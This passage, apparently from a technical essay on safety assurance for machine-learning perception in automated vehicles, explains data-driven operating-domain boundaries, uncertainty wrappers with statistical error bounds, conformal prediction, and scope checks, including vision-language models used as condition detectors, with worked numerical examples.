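An alternative is to collect records of operating conditions first and compute the boundary from them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this with kernels, which are smooth bumps centred on the recorded points. Each record is a list of measured values, such as speed and altitude. The bump around record *i* has height 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance:

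α*_i*(*x*) = exp(−½ × sum over *k* of (*x_k* − *x_ik*)² / σ*_ik*²),

where *k* runs over the measured values and σ*_ik* sets the width. The method then combines all the bumps into one affinity,

α(*x*) = 1 − product over *i* of (1 − α*_i*(*x*)),

and counts condition *x* as inside if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at some point, for example, the affinity there is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

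Bumps are wider where records lie close together and narrower around isolated ones, so a stray record expands the domain only slightly. The method sets the threshold using held-back records so that at most a chosen share of future records of the same kind falls outside the domain. If engineers also supply conditions known to be outside, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until the affinity at those points is low enough.

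Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system whose true operating domains they knew. The vertical part had 622,110 records and the horizontal part 385,925. At every threshold, more than 99% of the test points that the method admitted were truly inside the domain. If it had admitted every point, the figure would have been 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal. But the method admitted only 56% to 63% of the points inside the vertical domain and 41% to 66% of those inside the horizontal one, depending on the threshold, because the recorded flights did not cover the rest.

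In another test, they removed a region from the vertical records where two aircraft had little height between them shortly before their closest approach. They compared the kernels with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. The hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of new points from the removed region, compared with 4.2% for the kernels and 0.55% for the kernels with known outside points.

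Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary includes dangerous conditions that occur in the records and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. They did not test how mislabelled records or a change between development and operation would affect the method. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully. In a synthetic domain with five dimensions, a fixed threshold of 0.5 admitted 86% of the points outside the domain, whereas thresholds set from held-back records excluded at least 93% of such points in every synthetic domain where they were tried.

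A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, far more than the method's five dimensions. For a sign recogniser, the method therefore seems better suited to measured conditions such as rain, speed and time of day than to the image itself. A scope defined by those conditions can still miss changes in the image, as a scope written in words can, because a new sign design changes none of the measurements.

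Within those measurements, the method does correct a common weakness of scopes written by experts. An expert tends to give each condition its own range, for instance rain up to 5 mm per hour, speeds up to 50 km/h, and day or night. Together these ranges allow the combination of heavy rain, high speed and darkness, though the test may contain no images of it. A boundary computed from the records would leave that combination out. But an expert can exclude a danger that the records include, and can justify including a condition that the fleet has not met yet. Christensen and colleagues present their method as support for expert work, which seems right.

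### How a wrong boundary shows itself

A scope that is too narrow is easy to notice. Suppose the robotaxi passes 400 signs a day and its scope covers only 60% of them, about the same share as in the aircraft tests. A vehicle that could check its scope perfectly would reject 160 signs on the first day, most of which the recogniser would have read correctly, and the operator would soon complain.

If the written scope is wider than what was tested, errors on the untested signs go unflagged. For example, if a vehicle passes 400 signs a day and 1% are of types missing from the test, a recogniser that misreads 40% of those will make one or two such errors a day. Before release, engineers can look for this problem by sorting the test images by sign type, month, road and weather, then checking for groups that the written scope includes but that contain no images. The benchmark would fail this check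 against any current list of German signs because it covers only 43 types.

After release, someone has to check the signs that the fleet actually passes. If people label a random 1,000 of them, about ten will be of untested types, and the recogniser will have misread four of those. With an error rate of 0.5% on the other 990, the total comes to about nine errors, where the test predicted five. Chance alone could explain that difference. The ten signs of untested types are much clearer evidence that the test set is incomplete, but the engineers will find them only if they compare the sign types with those in the test set as well as counting errors.

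## Estimating the error rate for inputs that are in scope

An average error rate over all German signs is of little use for a robotaxi on a wet street at night. The uncertainty wrapper uses conditions that the vehicle can measure to divide the scope into groups of similar situations, and gives each output the error bound of its group. That bound is the *u* in the formula 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the input is out of scope.

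### The parts of the wrapper

The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so engineers can use it with a recogniser bought from a supplier. Kläs and Jöckel's design has four parts, and a final step combines their results into one bound.

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Quality model | Sensor readings and the camera image | Quality factors, such as the amount of rain |
| Quality impact model | Quality factors and a confidence level | The in-scope bound *u* |
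| Scope model | Sensor readings, such as satellite position | Scope factors, such as the country |
| Scope compliance model | Scope factors | The out-of-scope probability *p* |

A quality model can be simple. For example, the rain factor may just be the reading of a rain sensor, although Gerber and colleagues also suggest a separate neural network that detects rain in the image.

The alternative is to let the model estimate its own uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, for example, engineers train several networks separately and estimate uncertainty from how much their answers differ. Gerber and colleagues object that such methods need a lot of computation and generally lack statistical guarantees. A wrapper can also use information that the image doesn't contain, and engineers can rebuild it without retraining the model.

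### Growing the decision tree

The quality impact model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a leaf. To build the tree, engineers run the recogniser on labelled images, mark each output as right or wrong, and record each image's quality factors. An algorithm finds the question that best separates the wrong outputs from the right ones, splits the images by the answer, and repeats this within each group.

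Groß and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how well a question separates right outputs from wrong ones. For a group with error rate *e*, the index is 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is zero if the outputs are all right or all wrong and highest at an error rate of 50%. Suppose the recogniser misreads the sign in 50 of 1,000 images, which gives an index of 0.095. A question about rain splits the images into 800 dry ones with 8 errors and 200 rainy ones with 42, which lowers the weighted average of the index to 0.082. A question about darkness splits them into two groups of 500 with 30 and 20 errors, which leaves the average at about 0.095. The algorithm therefore uses the rain question first.

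The images for this step don't have to show each condition as often as it occurs on the road. Gerber and colleagues varied the weather uniformly in their training data, so the algorithm had many examples of rare weather. Groß and colleagues added each of their nine simulated defects at low, medium and high intensity.

Engineers and other experts can read the tree and check it against what they know. If it shows a lower error rate in heavy rain, they should look for a mistake in the data or a hidden cause, such as cars driving more slowly in the rain and so taking sharper pictures.

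### From counted errors to an upper bound

The algorithm chose the tree's questions because they separated the errors in one set of images, and some of that separation is due to chance. The error rates in that set are therefore a poor estimate of the error rates on new images, especially if the recogniser was trained on the same set. Engineers keep the questions but re-estimate the error rates by sorting a calibration set through the tree. This set represents the target application scope and was not used to build the recogniser or the tree.

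Leaves that receive too few calibration cases have to be pruned. Groß and colleagues allowed at most eight questions in a row, then merged small leaves until each held at least 200 cases. Using the calibration set this way does no harm as long as the engineers look only at how many cases reach each leaf. If they tried several trees and kept the one with the fewest calibration errors, the bounds would be too optimistic.

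They then count the errors in each leaf. If *k* of *n* cases are wrong, the observed error rate is *k*/*n*, but the true rate may be higher. The upper bound at confidence level *CL* is the value of *u* for which

sum over *j* from 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *j*) *u^j* (1 − *u*)^(*n*−*j*) = 1 − *CL*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate were *u*. At any higher error rate, so few errors would be even less likely.

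If a leaf contains no errors, only the term for *j* = 0 remains, so (1 − *u*)^*n* = 1 − *CL* and

*u* = 1 − (1 − *CL*)^(1/*n*).

With no errors in 200 cases, the upper bound on the error rate at 99.9% confidence is 1 − 0.001^(1/200) = 3.4%. A leaf of the smallest size that Groß and colleagues allowed therefore can't have a bound below 3.4%. The bound of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence in the Fraunhofer poster requires about 4,600 cases without an error, or about 5,900 with one. If only one sign in a hundred reaches that leaf, the engineers need a proportional sample of about 460,000 signs to get 4,600 cases there.

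An invented calibration of the robotaxi's recogniser shows how the number of cases affects the bounds.

| Leaf | Calibration cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, sign near | 12,000 | 12 | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| Dry, sign far away | 4,000 | 20 | 0.50% | 0.95% |
| Rain, daylight | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Rain, darkness | 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |

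The only leaf without errors has the highest bound because it holds the fewest cases. If the engineers merged the two rainy leaves, they would have 15 errors in 1,700 cases and a bound of 1.8%, lower than the bound for either leaf alone. But the merged leaf would no longer distinguish day from night, so a high error rate at night could go unnoticed in the average. The proper solution would be to collect more calibration data for rainy nights.

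The statistical margin is smaller in large samples. Kläs and colleagues work through a test of 100,000 images of stop signs, where engineers want to show a miss rate of at most 0.2% at 99.99% confidence. A miss rate of exactly 0.2% would produce 200 misses on average, but the recogniser must miss fewer than 149 signs to pass.

### The Brier score

Researchers usually score wrappers with the Brier score, the average of (*u_i* − *y_i*)² over a large set of outputs. Here *u_i* is the estimated probability that output *i* is wrong, and *y_i* is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. A lower score is better. An estimate of 2% adds 0.0004 to the sum if the output was right and 0.96 if it was wrong.

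The score has three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

To compute them, one groups the outputs that received the same estimate. Let group *k* contain a share *w_k* of the outputs, with estimate *u_k* and observed error rate *e_k*, and let *e* be the error rate overall. Then

- variance = *e*(1 − *e*);
- resolution = sum of *w_k*(*e_k* − *e*)²;
- unreliability = sum of *w_k*(*u_k* − *e_k*)².

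Variance depends only on the model, so no wrapper can change it. Resolution is high if the groups have very different error rates. The Fraunhofer researchers prefer to report unspecificity, which is variance minus resolution, so that lower values are better for every measure. They also report overconfidence, the part of unreliability that comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong. A wrapper that assigns 10% to every output has a Brier score of 0.09, all of it variance. Another wrapper assigns 5% to 80 of the outputs, of which 2 are wrong, and 45% to the other 20, of which 8 are wrong. The second wrapper's unspecificity is 0.0675 and its unreliability is 0.001, so its Brier score is 0.0685. Its overconfidence is zero because both estimates are above the observed rates of 2.5% and 40%.

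Unspecificity equals the sum of *w_k* *e_k*(1 − *e_k*), which is half the average Gini index of the groups. The tree algorithm therefore reduces unspecificity directly, at least on its training data, and calibration reduces unreliability.

Engineers can use this score to compare sets of quality factors, as Jöckel and colleagues did for their blood cell classifiers. They started with the strengths of the light signals from each cell. Adding the classifier's output as a factor lowered the Brier score for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from 0.00311 to 0.00286. Adding a measure of how many cells in the same sample had similar signals lowered it further, to 0.00259. Including the classifier's output could also help with traffic signs, since a recogniser that outputs "speed limit 80" may well be wrong more often than one that outputs "stop".

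Adding a factor can make the estimates worse, even when the idea behind it is reasonable. For natural killer cells, one of the three main kinds of lymphocyte in the study, adding each signal's rank within the sample as a factor raised the score from 0.00486 to 0.00588 (lower is better). Only the test revealed this problem.

### Pedestrians in a simulator

Gerber and colleagues studied how a decision tree's uncertainty estimate can jump between leaves, which is a drawback in practice. In their slides, a tree for pedestrian detection assigns an uncertainty of 16% to a pedestrian 11.450 metres away and 43% to one 11.451 metres away. Both numbers are correct as averages over their leaves, but a vehicle that brakes according to the estimate could change its behaviour because of a one-millimetre difference in distance.

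To compare the tree with smoother alternatives, they drove a simulated car through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran the object detector YOLOv3 on the images. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the pedestrian's true box was at least a quarter of the total area the two boxes covered. The calibration set contained 402,040 cases and the evaluation set 400,884, with weather sampled from ten years of German records. They did not tune the detector, and it failed on about 28% of the cases, a rate calculated from the variance of 0.203.

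One alternative was a random forest, which averages the estimates of many trees that an algorithm grows on random resamples of the data. Fuzzy and soft trees instead let a case go down several branches at once, with weights that change gradually with distance. In an example from the slides, a pedestrian at 8.76 metres belongs half to a leaf with an uncertainty of 38% and a quarter each to leaves with 8% and 24%, so the estimate is

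0.5 × 38% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.25 × 24% = 27%.

The smoothness increases computing time, since a fuzzy tree with eight levels may need up to 256 leaves for one estimate, while an ordinary tree needs one. The researchers also built forests of fuzzy trees and forests of soft trees, and called the soft-tree forests "bagged".

| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.0007 |
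| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0.134 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.00001 | 0.162 |
| Bagged soft trees | 0.163 | 0.00001 | 0.163 |

A constant estimate of 28% would have had a Brier score of 0.203, and the decision tree's score was 40% lower. The tree's unreliability was tiny, and its overconfidence was below one millionth. Gerber and colleagues conclude that the forest is less attractive in many cases because its unreliability and overconfidence were much worse, even though its Brier score was slightly better.

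That conclusion may depend on how they computed the parts. An ordinary tree produces only as many different estimates as it has leaves, so each group contains many outputs. A soft tree's estimates vary continuously, so almost every output gets its own estimate. If each output forms its own group, the observed error rate in a group is either 0% or 100%. Unspecificity is then zero, whatever the quality of the estimates, and unreliability equals the entire Brier score.

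In the example with 100 outputs, adding a different number of millionths to each estimate would leave the Brier score practically unchanged at 0.0685, but unspecificity would fall from 0.0675 to 0 and unreliability would rise from 0.001 to 0.0685. Every wrong output would also count as overconfident, because every estimate is below 100%.

The usual remedy is to bin similar estimates, such as all those between 10% and 15%. Gerber and colleagues mention binning only for distances and other input values, when growing fuzzy trees, and not for the estimates they scored. The soft trees' unspecificity is practically zero and unreliability makes up the rest of their Brier score, as one would expect without binning. The forests' results look like a milder version of the same effect, and finding out how reliable the forests are would take a new calculation with binned estimates. The total Brier scores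 don't depend on the grouping, so the soft trees are still clearly worse than the ordinary tree, and the random forest is still about 2% better than the ordinary tree.

A better reason to be wary of forests is that an average of bounds isn't a bound. Suppose half the images show rain, half were taken at night, and the two are unrelated. The recogniser errs on 20% of rainy night images and on no others. A tree that splits only on rain assigns 10% to rainy images, which is their average error rate. A tree that splits only on darkness likewise assigns 10% to night images. The forest averages the two, so its estimate for a rainy night is also 10%. But it gives that estimate only on rainy nights, when the true error rate is 20%. In a single tree, each estimate comes from counting the errors in one group of calibration cases.

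The study also gave its wrappers information that a vehicle would often lack. The simulator recorded each pedestrian's type, distance, and how much of the body was hidden, even for pedestrians that YOLOv3 missed. On the road, a vehicle that has missed a pedestrian has no distance to feed into the tree unless another sensor, such as radar, has detected the person. The results show that a tree can sort cases by difficulty when its quality factors are good, but they may overstate how well it would do with the factors available in traffic.

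### Several images of one sign

Groß and colleagues tested how much it helps to combine the images a car takes as it approaches a sign. Their neural network misclassified 7.89% of the images in series of ten. At each step, they then chose the sign type that the network had returned most often so far, using the most recent answer to break ties. This reduced the average error rate over all ten steps to 5.57%, and the error rate at the tenth step was 3.69%.

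Working out the uncertainty of the voted answer is harder. If the errors were independent, one could multiply the uncertainties of the single images, and three images with 10% each would give 0.1%. But dirt on a sign is there in every picture of it, so if the network misreads the first image, it will probably misread the next. Groß and colleagues tried the product, the highest and the lowest of the single uncertainties. They also built a new tree with four extra quality factors that describe the series:

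- the share of answers so far that agree with the vote;
- the number of images so far;
- the number of different answers so far;
- the summed certainty (one minus the uncertainty) of the answers that agree with the vote.

| Answer | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Ordinary wrapper, latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
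| Vote | Product over the series | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Highest in the series | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Lowest in the series | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Vote | Tree with series factors | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product had a respectable Brier score but by far the highest overconfidence. Taking the highest uncertainty avoided overconfidence but raised the estimates so much that the Brier score was worse than if the wrapper had ignored the earlier images. The new tree did best on both measures. Most of the improvement came from the share of agreeing answers, which on its own lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370. Adding the summed certainty lowered it to 0.0356, and the other two factors did not improve it further.

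The new tree gave its lowest bound on the error rate, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, in 65.9% of cases. The voted answers were wrong 5.57% of the time overall, so if the bound held, the remaining third must have had an average error rate of at least about 15%. The ordinary wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high, and it gave that bound in only about half as many cases.

### Conformal prediction

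Conformal prediction is another method that works with any model and comes with a statistical guarantee. A wrapper gives one answer with a bound on its error rate. Conformal prediction fixes the error rate in advance and returns a set of answers that is large enough to meet it. appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, gives the guarantee as

P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α,

where *C*(*X*) is the set of answers for image *X*, *Y* is the true sign and α is the permitted error rate.

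In a simple version, engineers run the recogniser on *n* calibration images and record, for each, one minus the score it gave to the true sign type. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 images and α = 1%, that is the 990th number. If it is 0.93, the set for a new image contains every sign type with a score of at least 7%. A sharp image may yield only "speed limit 30". A blurred image with scores of 60% for "speed limit 30" and 35% for "speed limit 80" yields both, and the car can keep to the lower limit.

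Strict error rates require a lot of calibration data here too. For α = 0.01%, at least 9,999 calibration images are needed. With fewer, the prediction set must contain every sign type to guarantee that error rate. *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* (2023) examines whether the method can give guarantees strong enough for safety-critical uses.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. The sets could contain the true sign 99.5% of the time in dry weather and 90% of the time in rain and still meet a target of 99%, if rain is rare enough. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods with each other and with a model that estimated its own uncertainty. The wrapper was the most reliable for the uncertainty of a single answer, as expected, since conformal prediction was not designed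 for that task. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods did best. It was better at adjusting set size to the difficulty of the image, and at keeping the target coverage within particular groups of images as well as on average. This seems the more useful result, because it suggests that the tree's groups can repair a weakness of conformal prediction.

A vehicle can also leave an input unclassified. *Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies conformal prediction to series of images from the German traffic sign benchmark. The recogniser makes no decision if no sign type meets a threshold for trustworthiness. A stricter threshold means fewer errors but also fewer decisions, so engineers have to choose how often the vehicle may go without a decision.

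Published results on the in-scope half of the wrapper seem to have been scarce since the blood cell study of November 2023. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project in which the institute and the automotive engineering firm IAV applied a wrapper to an existing IAV component, but gives no error rates. Later work at the institute, such as *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024), concerns scope compliance. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) puts a model's uncertainty into a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, together with the completeness of the data and the sufficiency of the ODD. Such a network can represent more influences than a tree of quality factors, but engineers have to specify or learn the probabilities linking its nodes,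 whereas each bound in a wrapper's tree comes from a count of errors.

### What the guarantee covers

A 2% bound on the error rate applies to the average over a group of cases. Suppose that 97.5% of the signs in a leaf are clean and the recogniser misreads 0.5% of them, while the other 2.5% have stickers and it misreads 60% of those. The average error rate is just under 2%, so the bound is correct for the leaf. But it is far too low for any sign with a sticker, and the vehicle has no sensor that can identify those signs.

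The bounds would remain correct if it rained more often than in the calibration set, because the only effect would be that more signs fell into the rainy leaves. But if more signs had stickers, the mix of signs within each leaf would change, and every bound could be too low.

The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. A tree with eight levels can have up to 256 leaves. If each bound holds with 99.9% probability and they are independent, all of them hold with a probability of 0.999^256, or about 77%. The chance that at least one bound is too low is therefore nearly one in four, and nobody can tell which one. To be 99.9% confident in all 256 bounds together, engineers would have to compute each one at about 99.9996% confidence, which raises the bound for a leaf of 200 cases without errors from 3.4% to 6.0%. Whether they should do so depends on the safety argument. One slightly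 low bound is acceptable if the argument uses only the average risk over many trips, but an argument about driving in rain at night is sound only if the bound for that leaf holds.

A more serious problem is that the binomial formula assumes independent cases. Groß and colleagues calibrated their wrappers on 109,760 images, with a series of ten images for each of 392 physical signs in each of 28 simulated settings. They note that errors within a series depend strongly on one another. In the extreme case, the recogniser would read all 280 images of a sign correctly or misread all of them, and the calibration set would amount to only 392 independent cases. Even with no errors, 392 cases give an upper bound of 1.7% at 99.9% confidence, more than twice the reported 0.72%.

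The effective sample size lies somewhere in between, since different weather makes the images of a sign less alike. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per sign and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same sign. If ρ were 0.1, the 109,760 images would be equivalent to about 3,800 independent ones. The tree with series factors was not measurably overconfident on the test images, which showed 392 other signs, so the dependence doesn't seem to have affected its estimates much there.

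In their blood cell study, Jöckel and colleagues had 2,294,156 calibration cells, but these came from only 33 blood samples. When they used the wrappers to compute a range for the share of each cell type in a new sample, some of the ranges were too narrow to contain the true share. They suggest that dependence between cells from the same sample could be the reason, and add that collecting enough samples to avoid this is nearly impossible in practice.

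Gerber and colleagues kept all images from one simulated drive in the same data set, which stops nearly identical images from appearing in both calibration and evaluation. This makes the evaluation fairer but doesn't make the calibration images independent. Engineers who want a defensible bound could calibrate on one randomly chosen image per sign. They would then need 4,600 different signs, all read correctly, to support an error rate bound of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence. A robotaxi that passes 400 signs a day reaches 4,600 encounters within twelve days, but in a district of 80 km² it keeps passing the same signs.

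More or better calibration data would reduce all of these problems, which concern inputs from the scope, but calibration data don't help with inputs from outside it. A sign in New York, close to the camera on a dry day, falls in the same leaf as a sign in Mannheim under the same conditions, because the tree uses only rain, light and distance. The New York sign therefore gets the same bound of 0.23%, although the 12,000 cases used to calculate that bound included no American signs.

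## Checking scope against measured conditions

The wrapper's decision tree can't distinguish New York from Mannheim, so a separate check has to establish whether the vehicle is still in Germany. Groß and colleagues name two ways to do this, comparing measured conditions with fixed limits or computing how similar the current data are to the development data. The first is simpler, and for position it requires a satellite receiver and a map of the border.

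Engineers write down a limit for each scope factor, such as position, date, road type, speed or weather. Comparing measured conditions with these limits gives the out-of-scope probability *p* in the wrapper's combined bound, 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*).

### From a limit to a probability

If every measurement were exact, *p* would always be 0 or 1. In the New York and Mannheim cases on Kläs and Jöckel's poster, *p* is close to 0 or 1 because an error of a few metres matters only near the German border, and both places are far from it.

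Suppose a car's satellite receiver puts it 8 m inside Germany, and the receiver's error has a standard deviation of 5 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the car is really outside whenever the error exceeds 1.6 standard deviations in the wrong direction:

*p* = Φ(−8/5) = Φ(−1.6) ≈ 5.5%,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With an in-scope bound of 0.2%, the overall bound is 1 − 0.998 × 0.945 ≈ 5.7%. Nearly all of that comes from scope. A recogniser with half the error rate would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points.

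| Measured distance inside the border | *p* | Overall bound with *u* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 50.1% |
| 5 m | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| 8 m | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 15 m | 0.13% | 0.33% |
| 20 m | 0.003% | 0.20% |

A yes-or-no check would report 0.2% at 8 m, and it would flip between 0.2% and 100% if the position estimate drifted back and forth across the border. Gerber and colleagues make a similar point about distance in their decision trees, where gradual transitions handle noisy inputs better. Engineers can also run the calculation backwards to find where the vehicle must stop relying on the recogniser. If the safety argument allows a bound of 1%, *p* can be at most 0.8%, which puts that point about 12 m before the border.

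The relevant position is the sign's, not the car's. If a car is 38 m inside the border and heading straight for it, a sign 30 m ahead is only 8 m inside. The estimated distance to the sign also has an error. If that error has a standard deviation of 3 m and is independent of the error in the car's position, the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 m, and *p* rises from 5.5% to about 8.5%.

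Assuming a normal distribution also understates the chance of large errors. Tall buildings reflect satellite signals, which can cause errors of tens of metres. Suppose this happens 1% of the time, and that the standard deviation is 50 m when it does. At a measured 20 m inside the border, *p* becomes about 0.35%, more than a hundred times the value in the table. Engineers would miss this if they estimated the receiver's accuracy only on open roads.

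The date needs different treatment, because a clock is almost exact. If the engineers collected their last test images in December 2026, a strict limit would make *p* jump to 1 on New Year's Day, although almost every sign would be the same as the day before. Setting *p* to the share of signs that have changed since the test seems more sensible. If 0.5% of the signs the fleet passes change each year, *p* is 0.25% after six months and 0.75% after eighteen. The clock gives only the age of the test, so someone has to measure the yearly rate of change by looking at signs.

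When a scope has several factors, engineers can add up the probabilities that each factor is outside its limit. If these are 1% for position, 0.5% for road type and 2% for rain, the probability that the input breaks at least one limit is at most 3.5%. This holds even if the errors are related, as they probably are for position and road type, since the vehicle uses its position to look up the road type on a map.

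### What the vehicle can measure

The factors differ a lot in how far the vehicle can trust its measurements.

| Scope factor | How the vehicle gets it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Clock | Very little |
| Speed | Wheel sensors | Small errors from tyre wear or wheel slip |
| Country, district | Satellite position and map | Reflected signals, tunnels |
| Road type | Satellite position and map | Outdated map, parallel roads |
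| Rain | Rain sensor | Spray from a lorry, a failed sensor |
| Fog | Camera or laser scanner, with software to interpret it | Missed fog, false alarms |
| Roadworks | Operator's map, or a learned detector | Works that nobody reported, unusual layouts |
| Unusual signs | A learned detector | The detector may know no more signs than the recogniser |

A sensor that fails silently is worse than one that stops responding. If a broken rain sensor always reads 0 mm per hour, the check doesn't detect a downpour. If one sensor in a thousand is stuck like this, rain exceeds the limit 3% of the time, and the failures are unrelated to the weather, they add only 0.003 percentage points to the average *p*, which is tolerable. But if water gets into the housing, the sensor fails when it rains, and the increase in *p* is larger.

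Fog, roadworks and unusual signs are harder to check for because the vehicle has to interpret the scene to recognise them, which usually requires another learned model.

### A check with a scope of its own

Suppose the engineers have put dense fog outside the recogniser's scope, and 2% of signs are in dense fog. They train a neural network to detect fog in the camera image. It misses 5% of foggy scenes and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. When it raises no alarm, the probability of fog is

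*p* = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.10%.

This raises the overall bound from 0.2% to 0.3%, an increase small enough for many safety arguments. When the detector raises an alarm, the probability of fog is 66%, and the vehicle should stop relying on the recogniser. On a November morning when half the signs are in fog, however, *p* is 4.8% even without an alarm, so the detector gives far less assurance even though its error rates are the same.

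The 5% is also a test result, and it applies only within the fog detector's own target application scope. If the engineers tested the detector only on motorways by day, they don't know how often it misses fog at night between street lamps. They could add a second check that detects when the fog detector is out of scope, but if that check is also a learned model, it needs a check of its own, and so on.

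The regress of checks that need their own checks can stop at an instrument simple enough for engineers to understand its errors from physics. A laser scanner, for example, receives light scattered back from fog droplets regardless of the signs in the scene. A check can also have a wider scope than the component it monitors. Unlike a detector for unusual signs, a fog detector does not have to interpret signs, so engineers can test it all over Europe, on streets with old or new signs.

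Adding an independent sensor helps because the vehicle then fails to detect fog only if both sensors miss it. Suppose the laser scanner misses 10% of foggy scenes and the vehicle treats an alarm from either sensor as fog. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the fog in 0.5% of foggy scenes, and *p* falls from 0.10% to about 0.01%. But if the scanner misses 60% of the scenes that the camera misses, *p* falls only to about 0.06%. Two networks that use the same camera probably have overlapping misses like these, since a greasy lens affects both. A second sensor also adds false alarms.

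### General-purpose models as ODD sensors

Building and testing a separate detector for every condition takes a lot of work. In May 2026, Ünal and colleagues examined whether one vision-language model could replace many such detectors. A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and outputs text, so engineers can add a condition by editing the instruction instead of training a new network.

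The dataset contains ten images for each of 232 visual concepts, 2,320 in all, and each image has a single label for its main concept. Because an image may also show unlabelled concepts, the evaluation could measure only recall (the share of images in which the model named the labelled concept), not false alarms.

| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather | Recall, signs |
|---|---|---|---|
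| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The wording of the instruction mattered more than the choice among the three best models. With a plain list of all 232 concepts, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.40. Splitting the task among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for road markings, raised this to 0.59, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.73. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 0.36. The best instruction used about 24,500 tokens (short pieces of text) per image and submitted each image five times, which seems impractical for a vehicle that needs a new answer about every second.

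Only 12 of the concepts concern weather, which makes 120 images, so a difference such as 0.77 against 0.69 could easily be due to chance. Ten images per concept also provide little evidence about any single condition. Even if a model recognised all ten images of fog, the upper bound on its miss rate at 99.9% confidence would be 50%. Most of the images show daylight scenes, so the results provide little evidence about conditions at night.

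In the fog example, a detector with a recall of 0.72 and the same 1% false alarm rate would give a *p* of about 0.57% when it raised no alarm. The overall bound would be 0.77%, almost four times the recogniser's own 0.2%. Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a vehicle to use such a model as its only ODD sensor. They recommend using such models offline, where people can catch the mistakes, for instance to audit a route before anyone drives it. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

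False alarms also matter, because a false report of an ODD violation could make the vehicle stop or hand over control for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic. For this reason, Ünal and colleagues prefer GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro for this task. On Mapillary Vistas, a public set of street images with fewer and coarser categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% of the labelled objects, but only 71% of its detections were correct. GPT-4o found 92%, and 82% of its detections were correct.

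### Working back from the hazard

All these checks depend on choosing the right conditions to measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, published in July 2025 by two researchers at the Munich institute fortiss, gives a procedure for choosing them. Its example is automated valet parking, where a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a free space.

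The engineers first draw a graph that links each ability of the vehicle to the conditions it depends on. For example, detecting an obstacle depends on weather, illumination and the angle of the sun. They then take a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and list the events that lead to it and follow from it. They use each event to identify conditions they should measure. The braking that follows a detection depends on whether the road is wet, snowy or covered in gravel, and an engineer who thought only about images might leave out these road conditions. Finally, they divide each condition into measurable ranges. Fog has five ranges, and the most severe is visibility below 60 m.

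A fault tree, a diagram of how events combine to cause a hazard, supplies the structure of a Bayesian network. Suppose, for illustration, that fog has a 10% probability of hiding a pedestrian from the detector and darkness has a 5% probability. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one hides the pedestrian is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%. If the car is also too fast to stop in 20% of these cases, the probability that the pedestrian is hidden and the car cannot stop is 2.9%. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. While the car drives, the network recalculates the other probabilities from the measured conditions.

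The result is more informative than a set of separate limits because it accounts for combinations of conditions. For example, moderate fog may be acceptable at walking pace but not at 30 km/h. The network also includes the detector's uncertainty, which the researchers estimate by running the detector several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs.

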